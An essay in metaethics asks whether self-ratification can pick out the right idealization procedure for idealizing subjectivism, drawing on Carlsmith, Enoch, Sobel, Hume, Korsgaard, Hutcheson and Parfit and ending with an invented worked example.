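# Self-ratification as a test of idealized values

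## What problem is self-ratification meant to solve?

Metaethics is the study of what value judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Subjectivists hold that a thing is valuable for someone because of that person's attitudes, such as what they want, care about or approve of. Most subjectivists add that the attitudes that count are the ones the person would have after some improvement, such as learning the relevant facts or clearing up contradictions. This view is called idealizing subjectivism, and the improving process, real or imagined, is called an idealization procedure. Different procedures can lead the same person to different values, so idealizing subjectivists have to explain which procedure counts. One proposed mark of the right procedure is self-ratification, which means that the person who comes out of the procedure endorses that same procedure.

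### What idealizing adds

In the simplest form of subjectivism, which involves no idealization, an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) criticizes this position for making everyone infallible. If having a moral attitude makes it right for you, however arbitrary it is, then you have nothing to learn, moral progress is impossible and reflection is a waste of time. Most people do not treat their own values this way. They ask what they would think if they were less angry or understood the situation better, and sometimes decide they were wrong.

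The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has described idealizing subjectivism as something like his best guess in metaethics, uses short cases to show how desires can be mistaken on this view. In one, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is really a simple, non-conscious robot. In another, Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not. An idealizing subjectivist can hold that both desires are mistaken by their owners' own standards, without claiming that sadism is bad independently of what anyone thinks of it. Alfred would not have his desire if he knew the facts, and Harriet would not have hers if she were the person she wants to be.

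The two cases differ in an important way. Alfred wants to make a conscious animal happy, and his trips to the park don't achieve that, so one piece of information is enough to correct him. Harriet may not lack any information. Two of her desires conflict, and a procedure that deletes the sadistic one favors the other, even though being about another desire does not obviously give a desire more authority. Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether idealizing subjectivism appeals to people too much because they picture easy corrections like Alfred's, when most of the work of idealizing involves people like Harriet.

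On his definition, something is intrinsically valuable, relative to an agent, if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. "Evaluative attitudes" covers desires, judgements, commitments and intentions, and different versions of the position rely on different ones. "Relative to an agent" means that the value gives this agent, and perhaps nobody else, reasons for action.

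The word "because" in the definition distinguishes idealizing subjectivism from belief in objective value. A believer in objective value could accept the rest of the definition, on the grounds that a fully informed person would know what is good and want it for that reason. Her wanting it would then be evidence of its value. The idealizing subjectivist thinks her wanting it gives it value (relative to her), with no further fact behind the wanting. This view suits people who doubt that values exist out in the world, and who agree with David Hume that knowledge can help you find the means to your ends but cannot give you ends. It also keeps a link between what is good for people and what could move them to act.

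Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) traces the idea in the theory of well-being to John Stuart Mill, who proposed ranking two options by the preferences of people fully acquainted with both. Philosophers who later developed or endorsed accounts of this kind include Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton. In Sobel's examples, what people want now is a poor guide to what would benefit them. A woman is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it.

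### Why the procedure needs a justification

Many processes change people's values without improving them. Brainwashing, or sufficiently thorough rewiring of the brain, could leave you wanting above all to eat bricks. Nobody would count that as idealization, but it is harder to decide what counts when the influence looks more like learning. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. An altruist discovers that it would convert her too. If her idealization procedure includes reading the novel, she will end up with egoism among her values, and if it doesn't, she may well stay an altruist. She is inclined to call the book brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live. She can't tell which opinion is correct just by predicting that hers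 would change.

Such disputes are straightforward to settle when the procedure measures something. An ideal watch tracks the time, so we can judge any proposed improvement to a watch by whether it brings the reading closer to the correct time. The idealizing subjectivist has no comparable standard, because on this view there is no truth about what is valuable for the altruist apart from what the right procedure would lead her to value.

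The subjectivist also cannot demand that a good idealization procedure leave a person's values as they were, because the procedure is supposed to work out what those values are from a tangle of desires, habits and half-formed principles. The demand would make sense for an imaginary robot whose designers had written a single goal into a known part of its machinery. They could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and then check that the goal had not changed. But such a robot would not need idealization, since anyone could read its values directly.

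In "Why Idealize?" (*Ethics*, 2005), David Enoch developed the watch example into an argument against the whole family of theories. As Sobel recounts the argument, Enoch begins with ordinary cases in which improvement makes sense. We charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because there is a fact about what time it is and we want the watch to show it accurately. If the watch's reading instead determined the time, nobody would have that reason to charge the battery, since "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". Subjectivists believe that attitudes determine value as the reading determines the time in this second case, so the challenge is to explain what reason they have to improve the attitudes before consulting them.

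Subjectivists could answer that idealized attitudes fit our convictions about value much better than actual ones do. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he points out that one could in principle devise a great many theories that fit equally well, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Subjectivists could also appeal to common practice, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them do try to imagine it more fully before they trust their desires. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that careful imagination helps them detect values that exist independently of their desires. He concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural rationale for basing value on actual desires, but the resulting verdicts are hopeless. Idealizing the desires improves the verdicts but leaves the theory without a rationale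 that a subjectivist can use.

Enoch allows one exception to his argument, for philosophers who openly offer idealized attitudes as a revised notion of value that keeps the parts of ordinary value talk worth saving and drops the rest. Sobel observes that several of the best-known subjectivists have presented their theories this way, so the exception is rather large.

Sobel's main reply, though, is that Enoch has overlooked the obvious rationale for idealization. Sobel discusses only well-being, and he agrees that idealization aims to reveal some existing facts, but he takes these to be facts about what an option would be like for the person who chose it, not about its value. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of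 toothpaste spoils whichever flavour comes first. They can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win. Their precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then determines which one wins.

On this account, subjectivists have a reason of their own to require accurate information. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart imagines the marriage falsely, so in one sense she does not desire the marriage she would actually get. If her desires are to determine what is good for her, it seems reasonable to rely on those that respond to what the marriage would really be like.

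Sobel also disputes Enoch's claim that actual desires are the subjectivist's natural starting point. Enoch's thought is that a person's good must engage that person as she actually is, or it will be something alien to her. Sobel replies that people are not usually alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good and do not feel that the answer threatens who they are. What does feel alien, often enough, is some desire that a person already has. (Harriet could confirm this.)

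Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returned to the fact that such theorists usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all. On information, Sobel seems to have the better argument. The watch analogy shows that a subjectivist cannot idealize in order to track independent values, but Sobel identifies something else that idealizing can reasonably aim at.

Accuracy solves Alfred's problem but not Harriet's. She could forecast her co-worker's humiliation perfectly and still both want it and wish that she did not. The ice cream test also depends on tasters staying the same from one spoonful to the next, but many of the experiences that shape people's values change the person who has them. Sobel had made a version of this point in earlier work. Nobody can compare all of her possible first kisses, because after a few of them she is no longer someone who has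 never kissed anyone. The order of such experiences may affect where she ends up (philosophers call this path dependence), and nothing resets her between them as a glass of water does between spoonfuls. Getting the facts straight therefore leaves open how to resolve conflicts and in what order to have experiences. A procedure has to specify both, and Enoch's challenge applies again to whatever it specifies.

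### Where could the right procedure come from?

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify the choice of procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by appeal to their actual attitudes, or by appeal to the attitudes they would have once idealized.

Full information is the most attractive candidate for a procedure that owes nothing to anyone's attitudes. Someone who knew everything would have got all that the world can give her, and if there are no independent values, she could not be missing any. The difficulty is the one that Hume would have predicted. If partial knowledge cannot tell a person which of two conflicting ultimate values to keep, complete knowledge cannot tell her either. And when theorists try to fill the gap with further requirements, such as empathy, vivid imagination or reflection in a cool hour, they bring in value judgements of their own. (Why a cool hour and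 not a hot one?)

Choosing the procedure by the person's actual attitudes is closer to the spirit of subjectivism. Harriet's procedure removes her sadism because she wants it gone, and someone else's might give more weight to consistency because that person values it. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. When they are not torn, this option leaves no way to criticize their current opinions about reflection, even if those opinions are foolish. Carlsmith mentions people who would happily endorse a procedure that locks in their beliefs very early and leaves them permanently deceived.

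Someone who naturally objects that such people would not choose that procedure if they had thought about it properly is relying on the remaining option, on which idealized attitudes select the procedure. That option is circular. The procedure that fixes what is valuable for you is the one you would choose if you were idealized, but the right way to idealize you is also the one you would choose if you were idealized. Carlsmith compares this to the suggestion that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select, which is no help to a committee that cannot agree on how to vote.

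People still argue over whether this defeats the approach. In a 2026 discussion on an online forum where idealizing subjectivism has many adherents, one participant presented them with a dilemma. If the idealized person's improvements include moral knowledge, the account is circular. If they include only rationality and non-moral facts, nothing explains why anyone ought to care what that person would think. A defender answered that nearly everybody would accept some changes to themselves as improvements in their moral judgement, and gave getting enough sleep as a deliberately dull example. A third participant doubted that such agreement could give deliberation any special standing, since people have equally strong convictions about other things, such as that nobody should torture their families. Anyone who replies that people would see the special importance of deliberation if they thought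 about it more is assuming what was in question. This is Carlsmith's circle again, and the people who raised the objection took it seriously.

The circle can't guide a search for the right procedure, because it gives no starting point, but self-ratification uses it to check procedures that come from elsewhere. The test is whether the person a procedure would produce would choose that same procedure. To apply it, a person works out what she would be like at the end of a candidate procedure and asks which procedure that later self would want to have authority over her values. If the later self names a different one, the candidate undermines itself, because anyone who defers to the later self must accept her view that they should have deferred to something else. If the later self names the same procedure, the question "idealized in what way?" keeps getting the same answer, and there is no contradiction.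 Carlsmith raises this possibility only to reject it as far too easy to satisfy, and a more demanding scheme with a separate check on every step invites a demand for checks on the checks.

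## Why would a faculty's approval of itself count in its favour?

The idea that a faculty earns authority by approving of itself is much older than idealizing subjectivism. It comes from the sentimentalists, eighteenth-century British philosophers who traced moral judgements to feelings of approval and disapproval. They faced a problem like the idealizing subjectivist's. If an act is vicious because we disapprove of it, we can't check our disapproval against a prior fact about vice, so it is unclear why that disapproval should guide anyone. David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) suggests an answer, though he never sets it out as a theory. He describes people turning each of two faculties on itself, with opposite results.

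### The understanding and the moral sense

Hume, in *Conclusion of this book*, the section that closes Book 1 of the *Treatise*, recalls his earlier argument that the understanding, left to its own general principles, "entirely subverts itself". The understanding is our capacity to form beliefs by reasoning. Suppose you add up a long bill and feel sure of the total. Then you remember that you sometimes make mistakes, and you feel a little less sure. But your estimate of how often you make mistakes came from the same fallible mind, so you ought to doubt that too, and then doubt the doubt. Hume thinks that each round of checking drains away some conviction until none is left. (The arithmetic is questionable, since you might as easily have overestimated your error rate as underestimated it.)

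Hume thinks that in practice these doubts don't last, because our imaginations are too weak to follow such remote reasoning easily. He does not think this weakness justifies dismissing them. A rule against accepting any elaborate reasoning would put an end to science and philosophy, and the rule would itself rest on elaborate reasoning. Without the rule, the argument for the doubts succeeds. So he dines, plays backgammon and talks with his friends, and when he returns to his speculations a few hours later, they seem cold and ridiculous.

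Book 3 ends in a very different mood, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard compares the two endings in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), a series of Tanner Lectures. By the end of Book 3, Hume has explained how people come to approve of a character. They put aside their own interests, sympathize with those who live and work with the person they are judging, and go by how such a character usually affects those people. Their approval therefore comes from sympathy, the tendency to catch other people's pleasures and pains. Someone who learns this about her own moral feelings can ask what she thinks of sympathy, and she will probably admire it because it is a generous trait. Learning where her morality came from gives it, in Hume's phrase, "new force".

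Self-approval is not automatic, even for a faculty that people trust completely until they look into it. Bernard Mandeville suggested, with some irony, that politicians invented virtue to keep the public manageable. Korsgaard allows that this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices began, but she thinks our commitment to them would not survive believing it. Few people would give up what they most want in life because doing so once suited a politician. The possibility of failure is probably the best initial reason to take self-approval seriously, since a true account of where our morality came from could weaken our commitment to it, and Hume's account, if true, does not.

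### The reflexivity test and the wider one

Korsgaard finds a general theory behind the contrast. She calls a mental operation that produces a certain kind of judgement a faculty, and calls those judgements its verdicts. The understanding produces beliefs, the moral sense produces approval and disapproval, and taste produces judgements of beauty. On the theory she attributes to Hume, we should accept a faculty's verdicts if applying it to its own workings produces a favourable verdict. She calls this reflexivity, and the requirement is the reflexivity test. Strictly, a person does the judging, by using the faculty to consider how it works and finding that she believes in it, approves of it or doubts it. Self-ratification has the same structure, with an idealization procedure in place of the faculty.

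Korsgaard distinguishes the reflexivity test from the broader test of reflective endorsement, which asks whether people who understand their moral nature have reason, all things considered, to accept its claims. They may consult other standpoints, above all self-interest. She thinks Hume relied on this broader test in his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), because in ethics, unlike in matters of belief, we can judge from more than one standpoint. In the book's concluding section, Hume holds that personal merit consists entirely of qualities useful or agreeable to oneself or to others. He can then ask whether each of the resulting kinds of virtue is good for the person who has it.

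Qualities useful or agreeable to yourself need no defence, and most people want others to find them agreeable. Qualities useful to others are harder to defend, and for these Hume borrows an argument from Joseph Butler. To be happy you must have desires whose satisfaction pleases you, and desires for other people's good work as well as any. They may work better, since benevolence is pleasant to feel and makes other people like you.

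Hume claims that it is in our interest to be people who value virtue for its own sake. Korsgaard points out that the argument can't work as advice to be kind for our own benefit, since only someone who really cares about other people can enjoy the pleasures of benevolence. The two tests also support each other, because the moral sense approves of whatever makes people happy, so evidence that morality makes us happy gives the moral sense another reason to approve of itself.

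### Nowhere else to stand

A witness who vouches for his own honesty adds little to his testimony, because a liar would do the same and because we can usually check what he says in some other way. Why should a faculty's approval of itself count for any more? Korsgaard finds an answer in Francis Hutcheson, whose work on the moral sense she believes gave Hume the idea for the test. To ask whether a faculty is good is to ask for an evaluation, and people can evaluate only from the standpoints they have, which she lists as the moral sense itself, benevolence towards others and self-interest. Nobody can step outside all of these and still ask whether something is good, because nothing would be left to favour one answer over another.

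The same holds for belief. Someone who starts to doubt whether her beliefs are true can't compare them directly with the world, because she can learn about the world only by forming more beliefs. She therefore has to assess the understanding by using it.

If this is correct, nobody can say what would meet a demand for certification from outside our evaluative nature, so the demand is not a standard that morality fails to meet. The remaining challenges are internal. We can judge morality from the standpoint of self-interest, self-interest from the standpoint of morality, and each from its own standpoint. On Korsgaard's reading of Hume, morality survives the challenge from self-interest and approves of itself, so "there is no intelligible challenge that can be made to its claims".

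This would appeal to an idealizing subjectivist because, if Hutcheson is right, every evaluation lacks the independent check that Enoch criticized idealization for lacking. Idealizing subjectivists should therefore not be embarrassed that their view lacks it too.

Hutcheson's argument shows how checking has to proceed, but it doesn't show that whatever passes the check is right. For that, it needs a premise that subjectivists accept and realists reject, namely that there is nothing beyond our evaluative standpoints for them to be right about. The fact that we reach the world only through our beliefs doesn't show that our beliefs make it what it is, and they could all survive one another's scrutiny and still be false. A realist about value can likewise say that our evaluative standpoints may be our only access to what is good without making it good.

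### The moral sense that approves of malice

Hutcheson's opponents were rationalists, who held that reason discovers moral truths and that no feeling could create them. In Korsgaard's account, they objected that we approve of a moral sense that approves of benevolence and would deplore one that approved of malice. If this preference came only from our own benevolent moral sense, it would be trivial, since a benevolent sense is bound to favour its own kind. They concluded that we must be judging both senses by some standard that depends on neither. The objection resembles one against the view that God's will determines what is good, since on that view calling God good seems to say very little.

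Hutcheson's answer in his *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*, included in the Online Library of Liberty's *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*, differs from Korsgaard's summary on an important point. He denies that anyone can call a moral sense morally good or evil. We do not call the power of taste itself sweet or bitter, and he thinks it makes no more sense to apply moral words to the faculty by which we perceive moral qualities. A person therefore cannot directly approve of her own moral sense as morally good. Yet the reflexivity test requires this approval, which is the first of the assessments that Korsgaard says Hutcheson allows.

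He comes closest to saying that the moral sense approves of itself in an argument about God. The moral sense makes us approve of kindness. God must have foreseen that giving people such a sense would make them happy, so the gift was kind, and we must approve of it. This is approval of the giver more than of the faculty. Hume seems able to go further because he had traced the moral sense to sympathy, which is part of a person's temperament, and the moral sense does judge temperament.

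Hutcheson's denial did not convince his contemporary Adam Smith. In *The Essays of Adam Smith*, Smith sets out the comparison with sight and taste, then argues against it with the example of a man shouting in admiration at something he ought to abhor. Smith thought that we do blame people for what they approve of. His example is persuasive, but it does not help against the rationalist, because the people doing the blaming have the benevolent kind of moral sense.

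Hutcheson concedes most of the rationalist's case on whether self-approval can separate the two senses. He imagines two people, one with each kind of sense, and says that each would at first think the other's perverted. He denies that this makes the two senses equally good, since anyone who observed them would find the benevolent one more desirable, but his reason is that everyone in fact has that kind.

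Hutcheson then looks for a judge with nothing at stake, a rational being with no moral sense. Such an observer could not find either sense morally better, but could see that one is much better for its owner. Others will love a person who enjoys helping them and will help him in return. A person who enjoys doing harm will make enemies, and even neighbours who share his tastes will want to destroy him to protect themselves. He would lose on balance, and self-love might lead him to act against his own moral sense, though he would feel dissatisfied when he did. Hutcheson compares the benevolent sense to a palate that happens to enjoy wholesome food.

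This is a real difference between the two, and even someone who is not benevolent can recognize it. The malicious sense could pass a test of self-approval alone, but it fails the wider test because it puts its owner in conflict with himself. This difference, however, depends on other people's power to retaliate. Hutcheson says that a malicious observer with nothing to fear would prefer people to have the malicious sense, and that an observer with no feelings about others would be indifferent. He denies that anything is preferable independently of all affections. He has therefore shown that malice is usually worse for malicious people, but not that it is worse in the sense the rationalist wanted.

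### The sensible knave

This reply relies heavily on self-interest, and Hume's sensible knave is the person most likely to test it. The knave generally keeps his word and respects other people's property, because he benefits from living among people who do so. But he cheats when cheating will make him richer without damaging the system. Individual just acts often fail to serve the agent's interest even though the system of justice does, so the knave seems to have found a gap in Hume's argument that virtue is in our interest.

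In the passage Korsgaard quotes, Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy a man who thinks the question needs one. If the man's heart doesn't rebel at the thought of villainy, he has lost a considerable motive to be good. Honest people value peace of mind and a clear view of their own conduct, which a knave has to do without.

At first sight, Hume's reply doesn't answer the knave, who wants to know why integrity matters. Hume seems to tell him that it matters to people who think it does. Korsgaard compares this to an old joke about a child who says he is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hates it. Honest people are similarly glad to be averse to injustice, for a reason that nobody without the aversion could share.

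Korsgaard argues that Hume's theory of sympathy lets him avoid the circularity. On that theory feelings are contagious, especially other people's feelings about us. If they find us detestable, we start to find ourselves detestable, whatever we think of their reasons. A knave will hide what he does, but unless he is very hardened, she says, knowing that others would hate him if they found out will be enough to make him detest himself. He therefore has a reason to avoid injustice that doesn't depend on his already thinking injustice wrong.

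She is right that this reply is not circular, but it is weaker than it looks. A successful knave's neighbours do not hate him and may well admire him. If feelings spread by contagion, he should catch their admiration and feel proud of himself. To feel ashamed, he has to be moved by what they would feel if they knew more, and he may be good at not thinking about that. The exception for the very hardened may also cover him, since Hume's difficult case is someone whose heart does not rebel.

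Having a reason to avoid injustice is also different from having a reason to be glad of one's aversion to it. If spinach made the child sick whatever he thought of it, he would have an excellent, non-circular reason not to eat it, but no reason to be glad that it made him sick. Similarly, a knave who is prone to shame might sensibly choose not to steal and still wish he were less prone to it. Reflective endorsement requires that people have reason to welcome their moral feelings, not just to avoid triggering the unpleasant ones.

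Korsgaard could answer with the rest of Hume's argument. The same sympathy that makes the knave ashamed would also let him enjoy feeling worthy of other people's love, and he may not be able to dull the shame without dulling the enjoyment. That is probably true of most people, and they would do badly to give up that enjoyment for some extra money. But the argument now depends on an estimate of how human feelings are connected and how much each is worth, and that estimate could easily be different for a particular knave.

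Gill (1996), in *A Philosopher in his Closet*, thinks Hume believed we can offer the knave only an appeal to self-interest. We might tell him about Robert Carre, the favourite of James I, whose knavery succeeded but left him more miserable than honesty would have. Gerald Postema had made the stronger claim that Hume's knave has no character at all, because people form characters only in company that affirms their existence. Gill replies that someone who grew up in such company could still later develop a character that includes regular plans to deceive it.

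### Did Hume hold this theory?

Among Hume's interpreters, Annette Baier is the closest to Korsgaard. Kelly (2004), in *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy*, quotes her claim that "Successful reflexivity is normativity", which means that a norm's authority comes entirely from surviving self-examination. According to *Baier's Hume*, a critical chapter on her work, Baier thinks reflection plays the role in Hume that reason plays in Kant, and that it separates mature, self-critical agents from people who merely conform.

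Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, observes that the passage about "new force" is Korsgaard's only direct evidence in the *Treatise* for her reading of Hume on morality, and that its wording counts against her. A moral sense that acquires new force must already have had some, so its authority must have begun with something other than its approval of itself. Loeb thinks it begins with stability. Our feelings about a person change as he moves nearer to us or further away, and these changes make us uncomfortable because they feel like contradictions. We therefore settle on a steadier point of view, and our judgements gain authority from being stable, whether or not we ever think about the moral sense itself. On this reading, reflective endorsement is valuable because it is one way judgements can become stable.

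Loeb also objects that if the reflexivity test is completely general and the understanding fails it, nobody has any right to her beliefs. Korsgaard tries to limit this consequence, unsuccessfully in his view. The problem also affects the moral sense. People approve of its origin in sympathy only because they believe Hume's account of that origin, and they reached this belief by reasoning. Yet Hume still seems to give reasoning some authority. Soon after the crisis he writes that reason "ought to be assented to" where it is lively and mixes with some natural inclination, and he is content for honest country gentlemen who never think about such matters to stay as they are.

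Kelly does not settle the dispute, but she finds substantial support for Loeb's reading in the text and worries about what it implies. Judgements can be stable because something keeps people from noticing the cases that would disturb them. Wartime propaganda stops people from noticing how much they have in common with the enemy. The public knows convicted felons mainly by their crimes, and affluent towns can write zoning rules that exclude poorer families who have no say in them. The people who benefit may feel no contradiction in any of this. Loeb replies that a prisoner still has family, friends and fellow prisoners, and that Hume's moral judge takes the position of those close to the person judged. He accepts that strangers will count for less on this view, and thinks that Hume accepted it too.

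Korsgaard's test may not handle Kelly's cases any better. Kelly takes the reflection at the end of the *Treatise* to be about how the moral sense works in general. A citizen could learn that her morality comes from sympathy, approve of this, and never ask whom her own sympathy leaves out. Someone can approve of a faculty and still make many errors in using it.

Gill raises a more basic doubt about whether Hume was trying to justify morality at all. Hume compares vice and virtue to colours, which the science of his day placed in the mind, and says that learning the same about vice and virtue has little effect on practice. Gill explains that someone who learns that colours depend on the mind may have to give up a theory about paintings, but the paintings will look as beautiful as before. When Hume does praise or condemn a practice, Gill thinks he does so by showing that it promotes or thwarts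 people's ends. The doubters seem to have the stronger interpretation of Hume, since the reading they oppose rests so heavily on a single passage. But someone could accept the reflexivity test whether or not Hume did.

### From no objection to authority

Korsgaard says the test shows only that our moral nature is intrinsically authoritative in a negative version of the sense that realists want. Ancient philosophers thought that people have every reason to be virtuous, because virtue fulfils their nature. On her account, the sentimentalists could say only that people have no reason not to be virtuous. She still concludes that our nature has authority for us, because we have no reason to reject it. She goes on to defend a Kantian theory of her own, which looks for authority in the agent's will.

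That last step also assumes that we may keep acting on whatever already moves us until something counts against it. This is reasonable for the moral sense. People live by it before they ask whether it is justified, and they ask because they wonder whether to stop. If they would approve of carrying on from every standpoint they can take up, it is hard to see what more they could want. But Hutcheson's malicious man could rely on the same assumption if he had nothing to fear from his neighbours. The assumption therefore allows people who already have a moral sense to keep it, but does not show that the moral sense deserves to guide them.

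Self-approval gives less support to an idealization procedure than to a faculty we already live by. A person does not yet live by the values she would hold after a long and largely imaginary course of reflection, and she is still asking whether to defer to them at all. To do so, she needs a reason to prefer this procedure to others. Learning that her later self would have no complaint about it removes one possible objection, but she would learn more if her later self rejected it. Similarly, believing Mandeville's account of morality would tell someone more about her own morality than believing Hume's would.

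## What does the test demand, and how many sets of values pass it?

A person learns less from a procedure passing the self-ratification test if many other procedures would pass too. If a month of careful thought passed and a month of hypnosis failed, the result would help her choose between them, but she would learn very little if both passed, along with most other ways her values could change. Carlsmith thinks a very wide variety of procedures would pass. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as endorsing a procedure, so the test needs to be stated more precisely.

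### What counts as endorsement

Let s be the attitudes a person starts with, P a procedure, and P(s) the attitudes she would have after going through P starting from s. P ratifies itself for s if a person with the attitudes P(s) endorses P.

The definition mentions the starting point because the same procedure can leave different people with different opinions of it. A year of competitive debating might make one student glad of the training and another ashamed of it. The person at the end judges the use of P on someone who starts from s, which is a separate question from whether a second round of P would change nothing, or P(P(s)) = P(s). A woman may be grateful for an education that would change her further if she repeated it, so her education passes although P(P(s)) differs from P(s). A recruit whose sergeants bullied him until he grew hard may be unaffected by more bullying and still think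 that nobody should have done it to him, so his training fails although its result is stable.

"Endorses" can mean at least three things, each stricter than the last. Non-rejection requires only that the person at the end does not think that using P was worse than using no procedure. Approval requires her to think that using P was better than using none. Top ranking requires her to prefer P to every rival, including no procedure. If v(Q) is the score that a person with the attitudes P(s) gives to an option Q, the three conditions are v(P) ≥ v(none), v(P) > v(none), and v(P) > v(Q) for every other Q.

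Korsgaard's conclusion that we have no reason to reject our moral nature requires only non-rejection, a condition that Hume's self-subverting understanding fails. Someone choosing between procedures needs top ranking, because two procedures that lead to different values could each win the approval of the person it produces. The proposal Carlsmith rejects is about which procedure a person would choose, and choosing one means preferring it to the others, so his argument has to show that top ranking is too easy to pass. If it does, the weaker conditions are too easy as well.

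### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith gives the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. P, applied to a person who starts from s, yields the values Y.
2. Whoever holds Y favours what leads to the pursuit of Y.
3. Treating P as the right procedure leads to the pursuit of Y, since it implies that Y is what this person should pursue.
4. So a person who has been through P favours treating P as the right procedure, which is to say that she endorses it.
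5. Steps 1 to 4 do not depend on which procedure P is or which values Y are, so very many combinations pass.

Step 3 also has a simpler version. P turned her into someone who pursues Y, and a person who cares about Y will usually be glad that someone is pursuing it.

Another of Carlsmith's examples, meant to illustrate path dependence, makes the argument look realistic. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. You would probably be glad that you met Suzy. If you had met a cellist that evening and devoted your life to chamber music, you would probably be glad of that instead. In both cases, your approval would come with the values, without anyone arranging it. Carlsmith thinks that a brainwasher could secure approval too, but his argument doesn't need one.

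Step 2 is not true of values that rule out the methods used to instil them. A woman might come to hate lying because somebody told her an elaborate lie for her own good. She cares about honesty, and the lie made her more honest, but she may still think that nobody should have told it. Carlsmith can accept this exception, because he claims only that the test is easy to pass.

Requiring a procedure to rank first seems to cause him more trouble. Suppose P takes ten years and Q produces the same values in a weekend. Someone who has been through P will rank Q higher, because it would have left her ten more years to pursue Y. P therefore fails, and if the list of rivals is long enough, nearly every procedure will lose to a version that takes less time or fewer resources.

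Requiring a top ranking rules out slow and wasteful ways of acquiring a set of values, but it rarely rules out the values themselves. Suppose that people who hold Y rank one procedure above all others. If that procedure leads from s to Y, it passes. If it leads anywhere else, every procedure that leads from s to Y fails. So Y has a procedure that passes whenever the people who hold Y think the best thing for s would have been to end up with Y, and people usually think this about their own values.

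### An undecided man

An invented example shows how little the test then rules out. An undecided man could spend a year in a monastery, at a trading firm or at a military academy. He could also attend a seminar whose teachers persuade everyone that values instilled by a course have no authority, or take no course. Graduates of the first three score each option from 0 to 100 by how much of a life it would devote to what they now value. The seminar's graduate judges each option by whether it leaves a man's values his own.

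| Scores given by a graduate of (all numbers invented) | Monastery | Trading firm | Military academy | Seminar | No course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | 80 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Trading firm | 5 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Military academy | 20 | 15 | 80 | 5 | 10 |
| Seminar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The monk gives the academy 20 because soldiers get up early and live together. He gives the trading firm 5, and the trader gives the monastery 5. The monastery, the trading firm and the academy all pass at top ranking, each by at least 60 points. If the man asks which of his possible future selves to defer to, they give three confident answers that he can't combine. Requiring a higher score would not separate them either, since a pass mark of 70 admits all three and 90 admits none.

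Carlsmith concludes that the results are wildly indeterminate, as they are for this man, and that they have only a very weak connection with what the person cares about now. He thinks the second conclusion is more important. The table illustrates it, because it has no row for the man as he is when he has to decide. A score of 80 measures how well the monastery suits a monk, and it would be just as high if the man had started out with a horror of prayer.

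Either problem could arise without the other. If the trading firm were the only course that passed, the result would be determinate, but the man would still have no reason to think it expressed anything he cared about. If a music lover's three courses led her to prefer Bach, Schubert and jazz respectively, the result would be indeterminate but close to her present concerns.

Carlsmith suggests that idealizing subjectivists could tolerate quite a lot of indeterminacy, because a person's possible idealized selves may agree on some things while disagreeing on others. If hardly any of them would spend their lives eating bricks, then eating bricks would be a mistake for that person. But this works only if the selves being compared are already plausible candidates, and self-ratification can't select those candidates, because the selves who eat bricks may well be grateful to whatever made them that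 way.

### Does a good procedure have to pass?

The seminar fails even at non-rejection, because its graduate rates it 0 and rates taking no course 60. But his opinion is not silly, and it resembles Carlsmith's view that hypothetical selves have only as much authority over us as we choose to give them.

The graduate's verdict does prevent the seminar from being an authority on the undecided man's values, because a procedure undermines itself if its graduate rejects it. But the graduate never claimed that the seminar had such authority, and if he is right that no course has any, the seminar ought to fail the test. So passing the test might be necessary for a procedure to have authority, but not for the opinions it produces to be correct.

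The philosopher Derek Parfit defends a similar position about theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considers the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you, and imagines that lie detection has become so good that nobody can deceive anyone. A person known to break his promises whenever doing so benefits him would be shut out of agreements that benefit everyone who joins them. He would be better off if he became trustworthy, which Parfit supposes would require him to believe that keeping promises is rational even when it is worse for him. By the self-interest theory's own standards, then, he should stop believing the theory, at least about promises.

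Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, everyone should stop believing it. He denies that this makes the theory self-defeating. People who gave up the self-interest theory for this reason would have better lives, which is the theory's aim. Being believed is not part of that aim. He says much the same about consequentialism, the view that our one ultimate moral aim is that outcomes be as good as possible. People who always tried to do the most good would seldom act on their love for particular people or on the other strong desires that make them happy, so the outcome might be worse than if they had different motives. In that case, consequentialists should try to acquire those other motives, and Parfit sees no contradiction in that.

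The dispute about self-effacing theories has continued since. *What are the Problems (if any) of Self-Effacing Moral Theories?* defends them against several standard criticisms, including that such theories fail to guide action and require people to deceive themselves.

Parfit's case carries over to idealization. Suppose that P leaves a woman caring only about her own welfare, and that she lives among people who are expert at detecting lies, as in Parfit's case. She will wish P had left her less selfish, so she will rank P below a procedure that makes people trustworthy, and P will fail at top ranking. This is another exception to Carlsmith's argument, since her values would be better satisfied if she did not hold them. But if her neighbours were easy to fool, she would do best to look trustworthy and stay selfish, and P could pass. It is hard to believe that whether selfishness expresses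 her real values depends on how well her neighbours can spot a liar.

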